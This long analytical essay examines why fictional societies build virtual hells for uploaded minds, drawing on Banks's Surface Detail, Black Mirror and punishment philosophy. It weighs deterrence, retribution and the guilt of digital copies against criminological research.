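# Why fictional societies build virtual hells: deterrence, retribution, interrogation and entertainment

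## What is a virtual hell, and how can its purpose be identified?

A virtual hell is a simulated environment where minds running as software suffer severely and cannot leave. The idea comes from science fiction, and probably its fullest treatment is *Surface Detail* (2010), by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks. The novel is set in a galaxy around the year 2970, where some civilisations record the minds of their dead and torture them inside computers, while others want the practice banned. The two sides have agreed to settle the dispute with a simulated war game. In *Computing hell* (Physics Today, 2013), Charles Day compares the novel with the work of the fifteenth-century theologian Denis the Carthusian, who told his readers to keep picturing a naked man in a glowing stove, never to be released. Unlike Denis's hell, which needed a God to run it, Banks's hells need hardware and somebody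 to maintain it, so it makes sense to ask who wants them and why.

A virtual hell has three defining features: the inmate is a mind that can suffer, somebody controls the environment, and the inmate has no usable exit. The first rules out a game whose screaming characters feel nothing, and the third rules out a horror simulation whose visitors can log off.

The last condition is that the inmates cannot escape, even though visitors may be able to leave. In *Surface Detail* two academics, Prin and Chay, enter their own species' hell while still alive to bring back proof of what happens there. Prin gets out but Chay does not, and the condemned around them never had the chance. Dying does not free them either, because the operators can bring the dead back for more suffering. Chay's captors eventually make her a kind of angel who can permanently kill one inmate a day. Brody (2011), in *SURFACE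 DETAILS by Iain M. Banks*, quotes her reply to the creature that gives her the post: "Death, real death is a blessing in Hell."

This definition deliberately does not require a particular purpose. A simulation counts as a virtual hell if someone made or maintains it so that its inmates suffer, or if they suffer severely for some other reason or for none. In Daniel F. Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), a simulated city exists for market research, and most of its conscious inhabitants don't know they are simulated. If life there became unbearable, they would be as badly off as Banks's dead, even though nobody had intended to harm them.

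### Uploaded minds, copies and subjective time

Uploading means scanning a brain in enough detail that a computer can run a model that responds as the brain would have. In Banks's novels, a device called a neural lace grows inside the brain and keeps the record up to date, and after death the record can go into a new body or a simulation. As of mid-2026, the technology is still almost entirely theoretical. Day put the human brain at 10¹¹ neurons with 10¹⁵ connections between them. He thought that storing a map of that size was already feasible in 2013, and that making the map was the hard part.

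An operator who has a mind as a file can copy it or reset it, which no jailer can do to a body. A copy may suffer while the original goes about her life, but the original may well regard it as a different person, which is a problem for any court that hopes to punish her through the copy. A reset restores an earlier saved state of the mind. Torture of a living body is limited because victims die, go mad or grow numb, and a reset removes all of these limits. In Banks's hell, Chay loses her mind, and her captors restore her to something like sanity before they find a new use for her.

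Subjective time is time as the simulated mind experiences it. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while electronic hardware switches billions of times a second, so a simulated mind could in principle live much faster than a biological one. Suppose it experiences an hour for every second that passes outside. A ten-year sentence then takes a little over a day, and if a technician forgets to stop the program for an hour, the prisoner serves another five months. In "The Sentence", an episode of the television series *The Outer Limits*, living prisoners experience decades of virtual imprisonment in a few minutes.

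A virtual hell inflicts suffering only if the running program can feel something. The stories assume that it can, but philosophers don't take this for granted. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with very large-scale suffering, says that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, but calls this position philosophically controversial. If those theories are wrong, a virtual hell contains no one who can suffer, though the threat of it could still terrify a population that believed otherwise.

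### Deterrence and retribution

Two of the reasons fictional builders have, deterrence and retribution, come from ordinary criminal justice. Deterrence means preventing an act by making people expect to suffer for it. It belongs to consequentialist accounts of punishment, which justify punishment by its results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001), such an account has to show that punishment brings benefits, usually less crime, that these outweigh the burdens on everyone affected, including prisoners' families and taxpayers, and that no less burdensome method would achieve the same benefits. Builders who sincerely aim to deter are therefore committed to using a gentler method if someone finds one that works as well.

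Retribution is making wrongdoers suffer because they are thought to deserve it, whatever else the suffering achieves. Philosophers use the term more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributive justice as the view that serious wrongdoers deserve a proportionate punishment, that it is good in itself for a legitimate punisher to impose it, and that nobody may deliberately punish the innocent or punish the guilty out of proportion. An endless hell for a finite crime seems to clearly break the rule against disproportionate punishment, so a character can have a retributive motive and still do what most retributive theorists would condemn. Some of these theorists would also dispute that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, because they think wrongdoers deserve censure and that any hardship beyond that needs a separate justification.

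A hell described as a punishment may be meant for deterrence, retribution or both. In the review *Surface Detail*, Hibbert (2012) finds both purposes in Banks's novel, where some societies threaten sinners with hell to keep them in line, and many also sentence people to time in it.

### Suffering as an end, a means or a side effect

One can largely tell motives apart by asking whether the builder would still want the suffering if he could reach his goal without it. If so, the suffering is an end in itself. If not, it is either a means or a side effect. To tell which, suppose the suffering stopped and nothing replaced it. The suffering was a means if the plan would then fail, and a side effect if the plan would carry on as before.

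Moral philosophers draw this distinction in the doctrine of double effect, which they usually trace to Thomas Aquinas. It holds that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when causing the same harm as a means would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bombers. One kills civilians to break the enemy's will, while the other attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die nearby. If the civilians had all left the night before, the second raid would still succeed, but the first would be pointless. One traditional version of the doctrine adds that an agent who could get the good effect without the bad one should do so. This section uses the same idea only to identify what people want, not to judge what they may do.

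A hypothetical prison warden keeps uploaded convicts in pain for simulated years and says that this stops them from offending again. An engineer offers him an edit to each convict's mind that would achieve the same thing and is painless, free and certain to work. If the warden accepts and turns off the pain, he never wanted it for itself. The pain was a means if fear of more of it reformed the convicts. If the confinement reformed them and the pain came from a software fault, the pain was a side effect, and he should have been glad to have the fault fixed at any time.

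The warden might refuse, though, and say that people outside have to see what happens to criminals. His goal is then broader than he first admitted, and the engineer can offer him convincing fake footage from an empty simulation. The legal philosopher Michael Moore devised a very similar case. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on retribution retells it, a judge must sentence a rapist who can no longer rape because of an illness. The judge could send him to live pleasantly on a tropical island, on condition that he regularly puts on prison clothes for a camera, so that the public believes he is serving hard time. The ruse would deter others and the illness prevents him from raping again, yet many people feel that there is still some reason to punish him more harshly. If the warden turns down the fake footage because he shares that feeling, he wants retribution.

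The warden may instead be a sadist, who wants others to suffer for its own sake. A sadist would make the same refusals, and Moore lists cruelty, envy and sadism among the emotions that may lie behind retributive feeling. To tell the two motives apart, the engineer shows the warden that one of his convicts is innocent and that another has already suffered everything his crime could deserve. A retributive warden would release both, while a sadistic one would find a reason to keep them.

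These offers work as tests because they are imaginary. A real warden could turn down the edit because he doubted that it worked, thought it wrong to rewrite a mind, or expected to lose his job, and none of these reasons would mean he wanted the pain for its own sake. Stories rarely present such a clear choice either. The next best evidence is whether the torment stops once a character gets what he said he wanted.

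Some cases are hard to classify even with full information. One difficulty, which critics of double effect call the problem of closeness, is that a harm can be so closely tied to the chosen means that calling it a side effect seems like a trick. A jailer who leaves a copy in an empty white room for a subjective year may say that he only wanted it to cooperate and that its misery was incidental. This is hard to believe, because the misery is what makes the copy cooperate. The market researcher with the simulated city, by contrast, needs the inhabitants but has no use for their distress. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed a category that includes both men, because each deliberately involves his victims in something that serves his purpose, whether or not the harm itself is useful to him. Quinn thought that harm of this kind needs a stronger justification than harm to bystanders. The difference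 between the jailer and the researcher still matters for identifying motives, because only the researcher could make his subjects comfortable and still achieve his purpose.

Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Almost everybody disapproves of hell, so readers may see cruelty in a character who is merely careless or busy.

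### Whose motive, and on what evidence

The test must be applied to a particular person, because the people who order, run, pay for or watch a hell can have different motives. In *Surface Detail*, the rulers of Prin and Chay's species use the threat of hell to control their population. But the machines that run most of the galaxy's hells are on the estate of Joiler Veppers, an industrialist who hosts them under contract. He has no attachment to the suffering, and secretly arranges for the machines to be destroyed when it looks as if the contracts might become worthless.

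Watchers also make the purpose harder to identify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on punishment lists benefits that a consequentialist might claim for it, including the satisfaction of people who want to see wrongdoers suffer, which might prevent private revenge. A government that punishes for this reason is using the suffering as a means, while the crowd wants it as an end. The government could therefore accept the engineer's fake footage, but the crowd would feel cheated if it found out.

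The reason characters give for a hell may also differ from the reason the plot reveals. Day reports that supporters of the hells in Banks's novel defend them as an effective way to discourage bad behaviour, but these are interested parties, and their claims deserve the same caution as they would outside fiction. Characters' actions are better evidence than their statements, for instance when they refuse an alternative or hide a hell from the people it is meant to frighten. Even this evidence is limited, because the author has arranged the actions too. A story can show that a motive is coherent and would lead somebody to build such a place, but not how many people have that motive.

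Researchers who study the far future use the term s-risk, short for suffering risk, for a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all suffering so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk now uses the phrase "cosmically significant amounts". Researchers sort these risks partly by whether anyone causes the suffering on purpose, which is close to the question put to the warden. A virtual hell may contain only one tormented copy, far too little suffering to count as an s-risk.

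The stories in the following sections were chosen because each shows a motive clearly. They are not a representative sample of science fiction, so they can't be used to judge how common each motive is in the genre. Many simulated worlds in fiction are pleasant, such as the seaside town for the dead and dying in "San Junipero" (2016), an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*. A few of the works do not involve uploaded minds. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer keeps the last five human beings alive to torment them. In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Bear" (2013), the staff of a park terrorise a convicted woman every day and wipe her memory every night. These two works are included for comparison, because they show that hatred and the wish to punish can also drive the torment of people with physical bodies.

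## Can the threat of a virtual hell make a population obey?

Prin and Chay belong to a species called the Pavuleans, whose politicians say that a hell keeps the living in order. If that is really why they run one, the hell has to change how living Pavuleans behave, and it can only do that if some of them expect to end up there when they die.

### A secret deterrent

The Pavulean authorities hide the Hell that is supposed to frighten people. According to Gizmodo's *In Iain M. Banks’ Surface Detail, a real war over virtual Hells*, Pavulean society accepts the idea of consigning people to Hell, while its politicians deny that Hell exists. Hibbert similarly describes a civilisation that runs hell simulations and tries to hide them from most people. Ordinary Pavuleans presumably have to rely on religious teaching and rumour.

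Norman's *The Culture of 'The Culture'* describes parts of the Hell that Prin and Chay infiltrate. Fingernails tile the roofs and stretched skin lines the walls of a mill. One ridge is a flayed, amputated limb enlarged to the size of a hill, and its owner still feels pain whenever someone walks over it. After his escape, Prin tells the Pavulean parliament what he saw and argues that it should abolish the Hell. Opponents of Hell rally around him.

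A politician who defends the hells argues, in a passage Abigail Nussbaum quotes in Strange Horizons, that the threat of punishment after death keeps Pavuleans "from behaving like mere beasts in this existence". He adds, in a line quoted in the review *Barely Scratching the Surface of Hell*, that hells are there "as a threat, to keep people in line while they're still alive". He concedes that other species may disagree. Norman finds the same argument among defenders of hell elsewhere in the novel's galaxy, who hold that fear of endless punishment leads people to live good lives. Their opponents think no such benefit could excuse the torture.

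The politicians' treatment of Prin fits badly with this defence. If they wanted people to fear Hell, a respected scholar who had been there and could describe it under questioning would be ideal publicity. Instead they try to win him over by promising to release Chay. The evidence that makes the threat believable also shows the public what is being done in its name. The politicians seem to expect that Pavuleans who learned the truth would close Hell down rather than behave better, and they may well be right.

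The politicians' offer to end Chay's suffering in exchange for Prin's cooperation also suggests that they don't want her to suffer for its own sake. They want to keep the institution, and giving up one prisoner is a small concession for that.

Nussbaum complains that Banks never explains who goes to Hell or for which crimes. She is criticising the novel's treatment of punishment, but the omission also matters for deterrence, because a threat can only steer people away from particular acts if they know which acts are punished. If Pavuleans have to guess, Hell might make them generally timid, or they might conclude that their behaviour makes little difference to where they end up.

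### Why run a hell instead of bluffing?

Running a hell takes hardware, power and maintenance. The authorities could store the minds of the dead without running them, tell the living the same stories, and save nearly all the expense. As long as nobody found out, the stories would deter just as well. Human religions have spread the fear of hell for centuries without a machine. Norman reports that Banks told Wired in 2010 that upbringing is the main reason so many people call themselves religious. If that's right, Pavulean parents could keep up the belief by themselves.

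A technically advanced population might want proof that a virtual hell exists, because people who know that minds can run on computers also know that their government might be lying about which minds it runs. The government could upload a volunteer, show him Hell for an afternoon and send him home to tell his neighbours. This tour would require a convincing simulation and one witness, who may suffer for a few hours, but not millions of tormented minds. The operator of a simulation controls everything the visitor sees, so the screaming crowds could be puppets with no experience at all, and the visitor would come home just as frightened.

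A sceptical public could insist on inspecting the computers instead. The inspectors would have to tell from the running program whether anyone in it could feel pain, and there is no agreed test for that. Prin's testimony has the same weakness, because a Pavulean who didn't want to believe him could accept his whole description and still say that the beings he saw couldn't feel pain.

A better argument for a real hell is that a fake one is hard to keep secret. Somebody has to build the puppets and guard the idle machines, and over several generations one of these people will probably talk. After that, nobody would take the threat seriously again. A government that openly runs a real hell has no such secret to protect, so it might consider the torment necessary for a threat that survives investigation. That argument could justify an advertised hell, but it doesn't help the Pavulean politicians,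 because a leak would reveal their own secret, that they are torturing the dead.

The rulers may also believe their own doctrine. Hibbert says that many societies in the novel already had a hell in their religion, and built one when they began moving people into simulations. Letson (2010), in *Russell Letson reviews Iain M. Banks*, calls the hells a network of "literalized myths and metaphors". A ruler who thinks that sinners must burn wouldn't settle for a bluff, because an empty hell would leave them unpunished. This explains why the hells were built much better than deterrence does. His motive would then be punishment, so he would keep the machines on even if nobody alive could learn of them. The politician who defends hells only as a threat can't use this explanation, because it contradicts his claim that they exist to deter.

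Banks's comments on why anyone would build a hell are closer to this account than to the politician's. Readers of the magazine SFX interviewed him in 2010, and GamesRadar+ republished the interview as *From The Archives*. He said that almost any sophisticated society would imagine a heaven, and that this leads to thinking about hell. One might doubt that anyone would want to build a hell, he said, but "some buggers might actually!" Answering another question, he said that many people in charge of the Soviet gulags at first thought they were doing right, because they accepted some suffering on the way to a better society. He was talking about the ethics of his fictional utopia, the Culture, but the remark fits a sincere operator of a hell equally well.

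He was more specific a year later in *In conversation with David Conyers* (Conyers, 2011). He thought most advanced societies would build real afterlives, but very few would be sadistic enough to include a hell. He also said torture had been on his mind since it became clear that Western states were using it after the attacks of September 2001. He did not suggest in either interview that a hell would improve anybody's conduct.

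Some of what happens in the Pavulean Hell could not deter anyone. When Chay has given up all hope, the demon in charge can no longer torture her to his satisfaction, so he gives her a little hope in order that she can lose it. No living Pavulean is meant to hear about this, so it adds nothing to the frightening reputation that a deterrent needs.

### What eternity adds to the threat

Even if the threat is real, public and believed, it isn't obvious that the punishment should last forever. People usually give less weight to harms that are further in the future, which economists call discounting, and a simple calculation shows how much difference this can make.

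Imagine a Pavulean who is thinking about committing a crime. She counts the first year of pain as 1, and each later year as 0.9 times the year before, so the second counts as 0.9 and the third as 0.81. An eternal sentence then has a finite total weight:

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

The first 30 years have a deterrent weight of (1 − 0.9³⁰) / (1 − 0.9), or about 9.58, which is about 96% of the weight of eternity.

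Suppose she thinks she has a 50% chance of being punished. Multiplying the chance by the weight gives about 4.8 for a 30-year sentence and 5.0 for an eternal one, so making the sentence eternal adds about 4%. If the authorities instead keep the 30-year sentence and convince her that the chance is 60%, the product rises by 20%, to about 5.7. Convincing her that the chance is a little over 52% would have the same effect as making the sentence eternal.

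Her doubts about whether Hell exists also weaken the threat. If she is certain that a Hell would take her but thinks there is only a 50% chance that one exists, Prin's testimony might raise her estimate to 90%. That would make the threat 80% stronger without any change to the punishment. On this model, the politicians are trying to suppress testimony that would strengthen their deterrent far more than endless punishment does.

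The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.9, as the following table shows.

| Weight of each year relative to the one before | Share of eternity's weight in the first 30 years | Weight added by making a 30-year sentence eternal |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 96% | 4% |
| 0.95 | 79% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 26% | 284% |

Making the sentence eternal adds less deterrence than raising the probability of punishment from 50% to 60% only if a Pavulean gives each year less than about 0.94 times the weight of the year before. A more patient Pavulean would respond more to the eternal sentence. The model also assumes that every year is equally painful, that she discounts at a steady rate, and that she multiplies weight by probability, which real people do imperfectly. It counts years as the prisoner experiences them. If an hour passes inside for every second outside, 30 subjective years take about three days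 outside, and someone who discounts by the outside calendar would hardly discount them at all.

The delay before the punishment starts also weakens the threat of an afterlife. If our Pavulean expects to live for another 40 years and discounts those years at the same rate, the entire eternal sentence shrinks to about 1.5% of its original weight, equivalent to less than two months of pain starting today. Rulers who wanted to deter impatient people would do better to punish them soon.

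Even a perfectly patient person has reason to discount later years in Hell, because it might shut down before then. If it has a 10% chance of shutting down each year, the later years become less likely at the rate used in the example, and this person would give them the same weights. Banks pointed out in the SFX interview that a virtual afterlife always has an off-switch. In his novel the hells do eventually end, and Chay gets out. A government can't guarantee that its computers will keep running or that its successors will carry out an eternal sentence.

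A defender of eternal punishment could reply that people don't add up years in this way. "Forever" may strike them as a different kind of threat, because a prisoner with no release date has nothing to look forward to. This is plausible, and it might make eternity worth much more than 4%. But the reply goes too far if it claims that people don't discount future pain at all. In that case an eternity of pain would have infinite weight, even a tiny chance of it should outweigh any earthly temptation, and believers should be almost perfectly obedient. The review *Barely Scratching the Surface of Hell* cites a 2009 Harris Poll in which 61% of 2,303 American adults said they believed in hell, yet Americans were far from perfectly obedient. Many of these believers no doubt expected forgiveness or thought hell was for other people, which would again make the perceived chance of punishment more important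 than its length.

### Evidence from ordinary punishment

Nussbaum remarks that once hell becomes a social policy, its existence reveals more about civil society than about religion. Hell can then be compared with other penal policies, and criminologists have spent decades asking whether harsher or more certain punishment does more to prevent crime.

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). He found much more consistent evidence for the effect of certainty, specifically the likelihood of getting caught, than for the effect of severity. He concluded that deterrence could not justify very long prison sentences. The economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary reached a similar view in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), finding considerable evidence that crime responds to policing and far less that it responds to the severity of sentences.

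One of the cleaner tests of deterrence comes from Florida, where a person who offends just after turning 18 faces much harsher punishment than one who offends just before. In *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), David Lee and Justin McCrary followed young people with felony arrests across that birthday. If longer sentences deterred them strongly, their offending should have dropped suddenly at 18. The estimated drop was about 2%, and the data ruled out a drop of 11% or more. One explanation is that these young people gave very little weight to the future.

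Severe punishment does sometimes deter crime. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who already had two serious convictions with 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Does Three Strikes Deter?* (2007), compared offenders convicted of a second qualifying crime with others who were tried for one but convicted of a lesser crime. The threat reduced felony arrests among those with two strikes by 17 to 20%. Unlike Pavuleans, these people knew exactly which rule applied to them.

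A virtual hell built to deter may fail because people's beliefs about punishment can have little to do with how offenders are actually punished. Gary Kleck and colleagues, in *The Missing Link in General Deterrence Research* (2005), surveyed 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties in the United States. They compared residents' beliefs about the certainty, severity and speed of local punishment with the actual figures and found almost no relationship. If people don't notice how severely their local courts punish offenders, tormenting the dead on a hidden computer is unlikely to change their expectations either.

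None of these studies involved punishments anything like Banks's, and it would be rash to extrapolate from a few extra years in prison to being flayed. A sufficiently horrible penalty might affect people in a way that prison doesn't. But politicians who want to run a hell need that to be true, and the research on prisons gives them little reason to expect it.

### Belief in hell and conduct

Psychologists have tested the religious version of the threat more directly. In *Mean Gods Make Good People* (2011), Azim Shariff and Ara Norenzayan gave students an arithmetic task on which they could cheat anonymously. Belief in God did not by itself predict who cheated. Students who saw God as punishing and less loving cheated less than those who saw him as kind, even after the researchers controlled for personality, religious affiliation and several other differences. This lends some support to the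 Pavulean politician's view, but the two studies were small, and the researchers measured views of God that the students already held, so something else may have made some students both more honest and more inclined to believe in a stern God.

Shariff and Mijke Rhemtulla then compared whole countries in *Divergent Effects of Beliefs in Heaven and Hell on National Crime Rates* (2012), using crime statistics and surveys of about 143,000 people in 67 countries. After accounting for belief in heaven, which was associated with more crime, they found less crime in countries where more people believed in hell. The pattern remained when they controlled for national income, inequality and other factors.

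Comparisons like this are fragile. Police forces record crime differently, and a country where most people fear hell may also have strict families or a strict state. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history and religion, so these 67 countries provide less independent evidence than 67 unrelated countries would. In *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (2023), Scott Claessens and colleagues reanalysed twelve published correlations between national characteristics. After they allowed for geographical and cultural closeness, half were compatible with no relationship.

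*Moralizing gods, impartiality and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang et al., 2019) provides better evidence. Its 2,228 participants, who included foragers, herders and wage labourers, divided money between other people and either themselves or their local community. Those who saw their god as more watchful and punitive favoured their own community less and gave more to distant strangers of the same religion. The study is still correlational, and sharing money in a game differs from obeying a government, but it makes the earlier results harder to dismiss as a quirk of Canadian students.

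Fear of supernatural punishment probably has some influence on how people behave, though nobody has shown that it is large. Even a large effect would not give the Pavuleans a reason to build a hell, because the people in these studies had never seen one or met anyone who had come back from one. Any effect their beliefs had on their behavior did not require anyone to be tortured.

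## Why would a court punish a digital copy?

Besides deterring others, a court may punish offenders to give them what they deserve, to change them so that they no longer want to offend (rehabilitation), or to hold them where they cannot do so (incapacitation). None of these aims depends on what the public believes about the prison, so a hell for convicts could in principle succeed where the Pavulean one fails.

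### Three simulated sentences

In the *Black Mirror* episode "White Christmas" (2014), Joe Potter kills his former fiancée's father with a snow globe and flees, leaving a small girl alone in the house. She walks out into the snow to find help and freezes to death. The police copy Joe's mind, and the copy confesses after five subjective years in a simulated cabin. An officer then sets the simulation to run at 1,000 years a minute while a Christmas pop song plays over and over. At that rate, the copy lives through 1.44 million years for every day the machine stays on. The living Joe is in a cell, and the authorities will use the copy's confession to convict him.

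In "Hard Time" (1996), an episode of *Star Trek: Deep Space Nine*, the authorities on the planet Argratha punish convicts themselves rather than digital copies of them. Instead of locking convicts up, they implant memories of a prison term. They wrongly convict an engineer, Miles O'Brien, of espionage and give him about 20 years of these memories within a few hours. He then goes home to his wife and daughter. He remembers killing his cellmate, Ee'char, in a quarrel over food, though Ee'char never existed.

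Hannu Rajaniemi's novel *The Quantum Thief* (2010) opens in the Dilemma Prison, which belongs to the Sobornost, a powerful society of uploaded minds. Its inmates include copies of the thief Jean le Flambeur. Inmates face each other in pairs with guns, and each has to decide whether to shoot. Anyone who dies wakes up for another round, and the game is meant to breed cooperation.

### What could these sentences achieve?

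The torment of Joe's copy is useless as a deterrent because nobody but the police seems to know about it, whereas the punishment in "White Bear" is staged for an audience. Even a public version could be faked, as the Pavulean Hell could have been, and Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002) note in *Why Do We Punish?* that deterrence theory, taken strictly, allows sham punishments. The Argrathi penalty looks more promising because it is official and takes effect at once. But a thief who hears that convicts are home by the evening may not fear it much until he has been through it.

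Incapacitation is no reason to torment an uploaded mind, because an operator can stop it from harming anyone by pausing it, and a paused mind feels nothing. Joe's copy was never a danger, since it had no body and couldn't leave the cabin. The living Joe might kill again, but he is held in an ordinary cell. The Argrathi don't incapacitate anybody. If O'Brien had been a violent criminal, they would have released him the same day, embittered by 20 years of remembered imprisonment.

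Rehabilitation is a more serious possibility, though nobody attempts it with Joe's copy. O'Brien comes home angrier and more dangerous. He nearly hits his daughter and comes close to killing himself. The Argrathi might still find public support for their method. Mott and Solomon (2025) found that laypeople base their predictions of how a punishment will affect someone's future behaviour on what that person believes about it, even when the belief is false. O'Brien fully believes he spent 20 years in prison. But the study only measured onlookers' predictions, so it doesn't show that a false memory of prison would reform anyone.

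The Dilemma Prison's theory of reform is more definite. It is based on the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Suppose two inmates get 3 points each if both hold their fire and 1 each if both shoot. If only one shoots, he gets 5 and his victim gets 0. Shooting scores higher whatever the other man does, earning 5 instead of 3 if the other holds his fire and 1 instead of 0 if the other shoots. Two selfish players will therefore both shoot and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held their fire.

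Repeating the game can change this, because a player who cheats in one round may suffer for it in later ones. Suppose a partner holds his fire until somebody betrays him, then shoots in every later round. If the chance of another round with him is always *p*, cooperating throughout is worth 3 / (1 − *p*) points on average, and betraying him at once is worth 5 + *p* / (1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well whenever *p* is one half or more. Real players often see the advantage. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the colleagues frequently cooperated.

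An inmate can learn from the prison's game that cooperating benefits him when he will meet the same people again. A thief seldom meets his victims twice, so le Flambeur could learn this fully and still go back to stealing. The game evidently rewards successful cheats as well, since one inmate, the All-Defector, never cooperates and gets away with it.

Breeding is also different from reform. If the operators multiply the copies that cooperate and discard the rest, the prison population will become more cooperative even if no inmate changes his mind. Breeders can produce tamer foxes in the same way, without taming any individual fox. The Sobornost might end up with a le Flambeur it could trust, but the copies it discarded would have suffered and died without being reformed.

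Retribution is the only one of the four aims that might apply to Joe's copy, because it alone could justify suffering that nobody hears about, learns from or needs for protection. It would still require the copy to be guilty and the punishment to be proportionate.

### Roache's thousand-year sentence

The philosopher Rebecca Roache considered whether technology could make punishments that are now too light proportionate to the crime. In August 2013 a British court sentenced the mother and stepfather of four-year-old Daniel Pelka, whom they had starved, tortured and murdered, to at least 30 years in prison. In *Enhanced punishment*, Roache called this "almost laughably inadequate". In prison they would have food, clean cells, medical care and a complaints procedure, all of which they had denied Daniel.

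Roache ruled out the death penalty and suggested four ways of making prison more severe. Life extension could allow sentences of several hundred years. Research on how people perceive time could help to design prisons where time seems to pass slowly. Robot guards would remove the need to keep prisoners content for the sake of human staff. Finally, an uploaded mind running a million times faster than normal could serve 1,000 years in about eight and a half hours, and a few more hours would provide centuries of rehabilitation. The copy in "White Christmas" runs more than 500 times faster than that, so the same sentence takes a minute.

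Many readers thought Roache was recommending these methods. A critic in The New Atlantis, an American journal, complained that she had argued at length for an idea she later claimed only to be exploring. The complaint is understandable, because the original post said that technology might make punishment harsher without making it inhumane, and it contained few warnings. In 2014 Roache added a note saying she did not advocate the methods. She explained in *The future of punishment* that she was asking what a retributivist would have to accept, and she conceded in the comments that the first post had been unusually emotional.

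Roache's position is more moderate. In an interview in *More cyborg justice*, Roache (2014) said that she was not a strong retributivist and did not favour "eye for an eye" punishments, but that a system with no concern for desert would be unjust. She argued that nobody given the choice would prefer Daniel's fate to his murderers' sentence. If so, their punishment was lighter than their crime, and a pure retributivist seems committed to wanting a harsher one. She later became less sure that the technologies would provide it. Many American prisoners sentenced to death ask for life imprisonment instead, so a longer sentence isn't always a worse one.

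Probably the best objection came from the philosopher David Wallace, in a comment on the original post. He wrote that whips, racks and starvation diets already exist, and Britain doesn't use them because it thinks the state should not inflict such suffering on anyone. So it has already given up the idea that a punishment must match the suffering the crime caused, and new machines don't change that. Roache replied that there might be room to make the most severe sentences more unpleasant before they become inhumane. That may be true, but it doesn't solve her original problem, because a humane punishment would still be much lighter than what Daniel went through, and one that matched it would be torture.

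In *Reconsidering the Ethics of Enhanced Punishment*, Luke Davies argued that Roache's methods were torture. A drug that speeds up a prisoner's thoughts while the world around him stays slow, he wrote, confines him to his own mind until it wears off. He considered a thousand simulated years of hard labour equally damaging, though he admitted he had no principle for separating severe punishment from torture. Anders Sandberg, who was writing a paper on the subject with Roache, replied that people adapt to bad conditions better than we expect. But he also said that rehabilitation and incapacitation were more plausible reasons for punishing, and that neither benefits from extra suffering.

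Other critics worried about the institutions that would carry out the punishment. *Robot Ethics* (2013), a post on a legal blog, objected that Roache treated prison as retribution and ignored containment. Fight Aging!'s *And Now For Something Reprehensible* (2013) warned that states soon use methods designed for the worst offenders on everyone who lacks the power or money to avoid them. In "White Christmas", punishing a copy is already so routine that an officer can do it without asking a judge.

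### Can a copy inherit guilt?

Roache also doubted that uploading could work as a punishment. To punish a criminal this way, we would have to know that scanning moves him into the computer, and doesn't kill him or make a copy. She thought philosophers were unlikely ever to settle the question well enough for a court to rely on the answer.

One argument for holding a copy responsible is that it shares so much with the original. Joe's copy remembers picking up the snow globe, has Joe's temper and grievances, and believes it is Joe for most of the episode. If a court punishes people for their character and choices, it will find the same character in the copy and a memory of the same choice.

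A court would also have a practical reason to punish a copy, because anyone who could afford a scan could escape a murder charge if every upload started with a clean record. Suppose a murderer has his brain scanned the morning after the crime, by a method that destroys it, and wakes up as a program. He would presumably still want access to his bank account, and it would be odd to let him inherit the money without also facing the charge.

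The case against punishing the copy is that it did not exist when Joe killed anyone. It was created later with a memory of the murder, and a memory is not enough to make somebody guilty. O'Brien is consumed by guilt because he remembers killing Ee'char, but he has killed nobody. Joe's copy remembers a real murder, but that doesn't make it guilty either. A stranger implanted with Joe's memory would also remember a real murder, and no fair court would convict him.

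Having the same character as Joe isn't enough to make a copy deserve punishment either. If the police had copied him the day before the murder, the copy would have the same temper and might well have done the same thing, but it would not have killed anyone. Roache gives a similar example in the interview, citing a study that linked maltreatment of children with a certain genotype to antisocial behaviour in adulthood. A state that cared only about preventing crime might imprison such children for life, which she calls abhorrent. In her view, giving people what they deserve means leaving the innocent alone as well as punishing the guilty.

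A defender of inherited guilt can reply that a copy is guilty only if it has the memory, the character and the right kind of causal connection to the person who acted. This excludes the stranger and the earlier copy, and it resembles a respectable philosophical account of what makes someone the same person over time. But when there are many copies, neither giving each the full sentence nor dividing it among them looks like justice. Suppose the murder deserves 30 years and the police make 1,000 copies of Joe after it. If each copy deserves the full sentence, one murder leads to 30,000 years of imprisonment, and the police could double that by making another thousand copies. If the copies share the sentence, each serves about 11 days.

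The objection is strongest when the original is still alive, as he is in "White Christmas". If the copy is Joe, the authorities will punish him twice for one crime. If it is somebody else, the officer is tormenting an innocent person. The murderer who destroyed his own brain is a harder case, because there is nobody else to punish and he arranged the upload himself. A court might reasonably hold that upload responsible, but that would not justify what happens to Joe's copy.

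### Proportion when time costs nothing

Even if Joe's copy were as guilty as Joe, it would soon have served any finite sentence. At 1,000 years a minute, it serves a 30-year sentence in 1.8 seconds and 48,000 of them in the first day. Charlie Brooker, who wrote the episode, said of Joe's punishment that "he did and he didn't" deserve it, but a retributive theory that requires proportion would have to condemn the punishment.

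Ordinary prison sentences are limited partly because prisoners die and are expensive to keep alive. The Long and Short's *How radical life extension will transform how we think about punishment* put the cost in Britain at more than £30,000 per prisoner per year, so a 1,000-year sentence would cost over £30 million. A government that can impose the same sentence overnight for the price of some computing no longer has to consider whether it is worth the money. The only remaining limit is the judge's sense of proportion, which is absent in "White Christmas" because no judge is involved.

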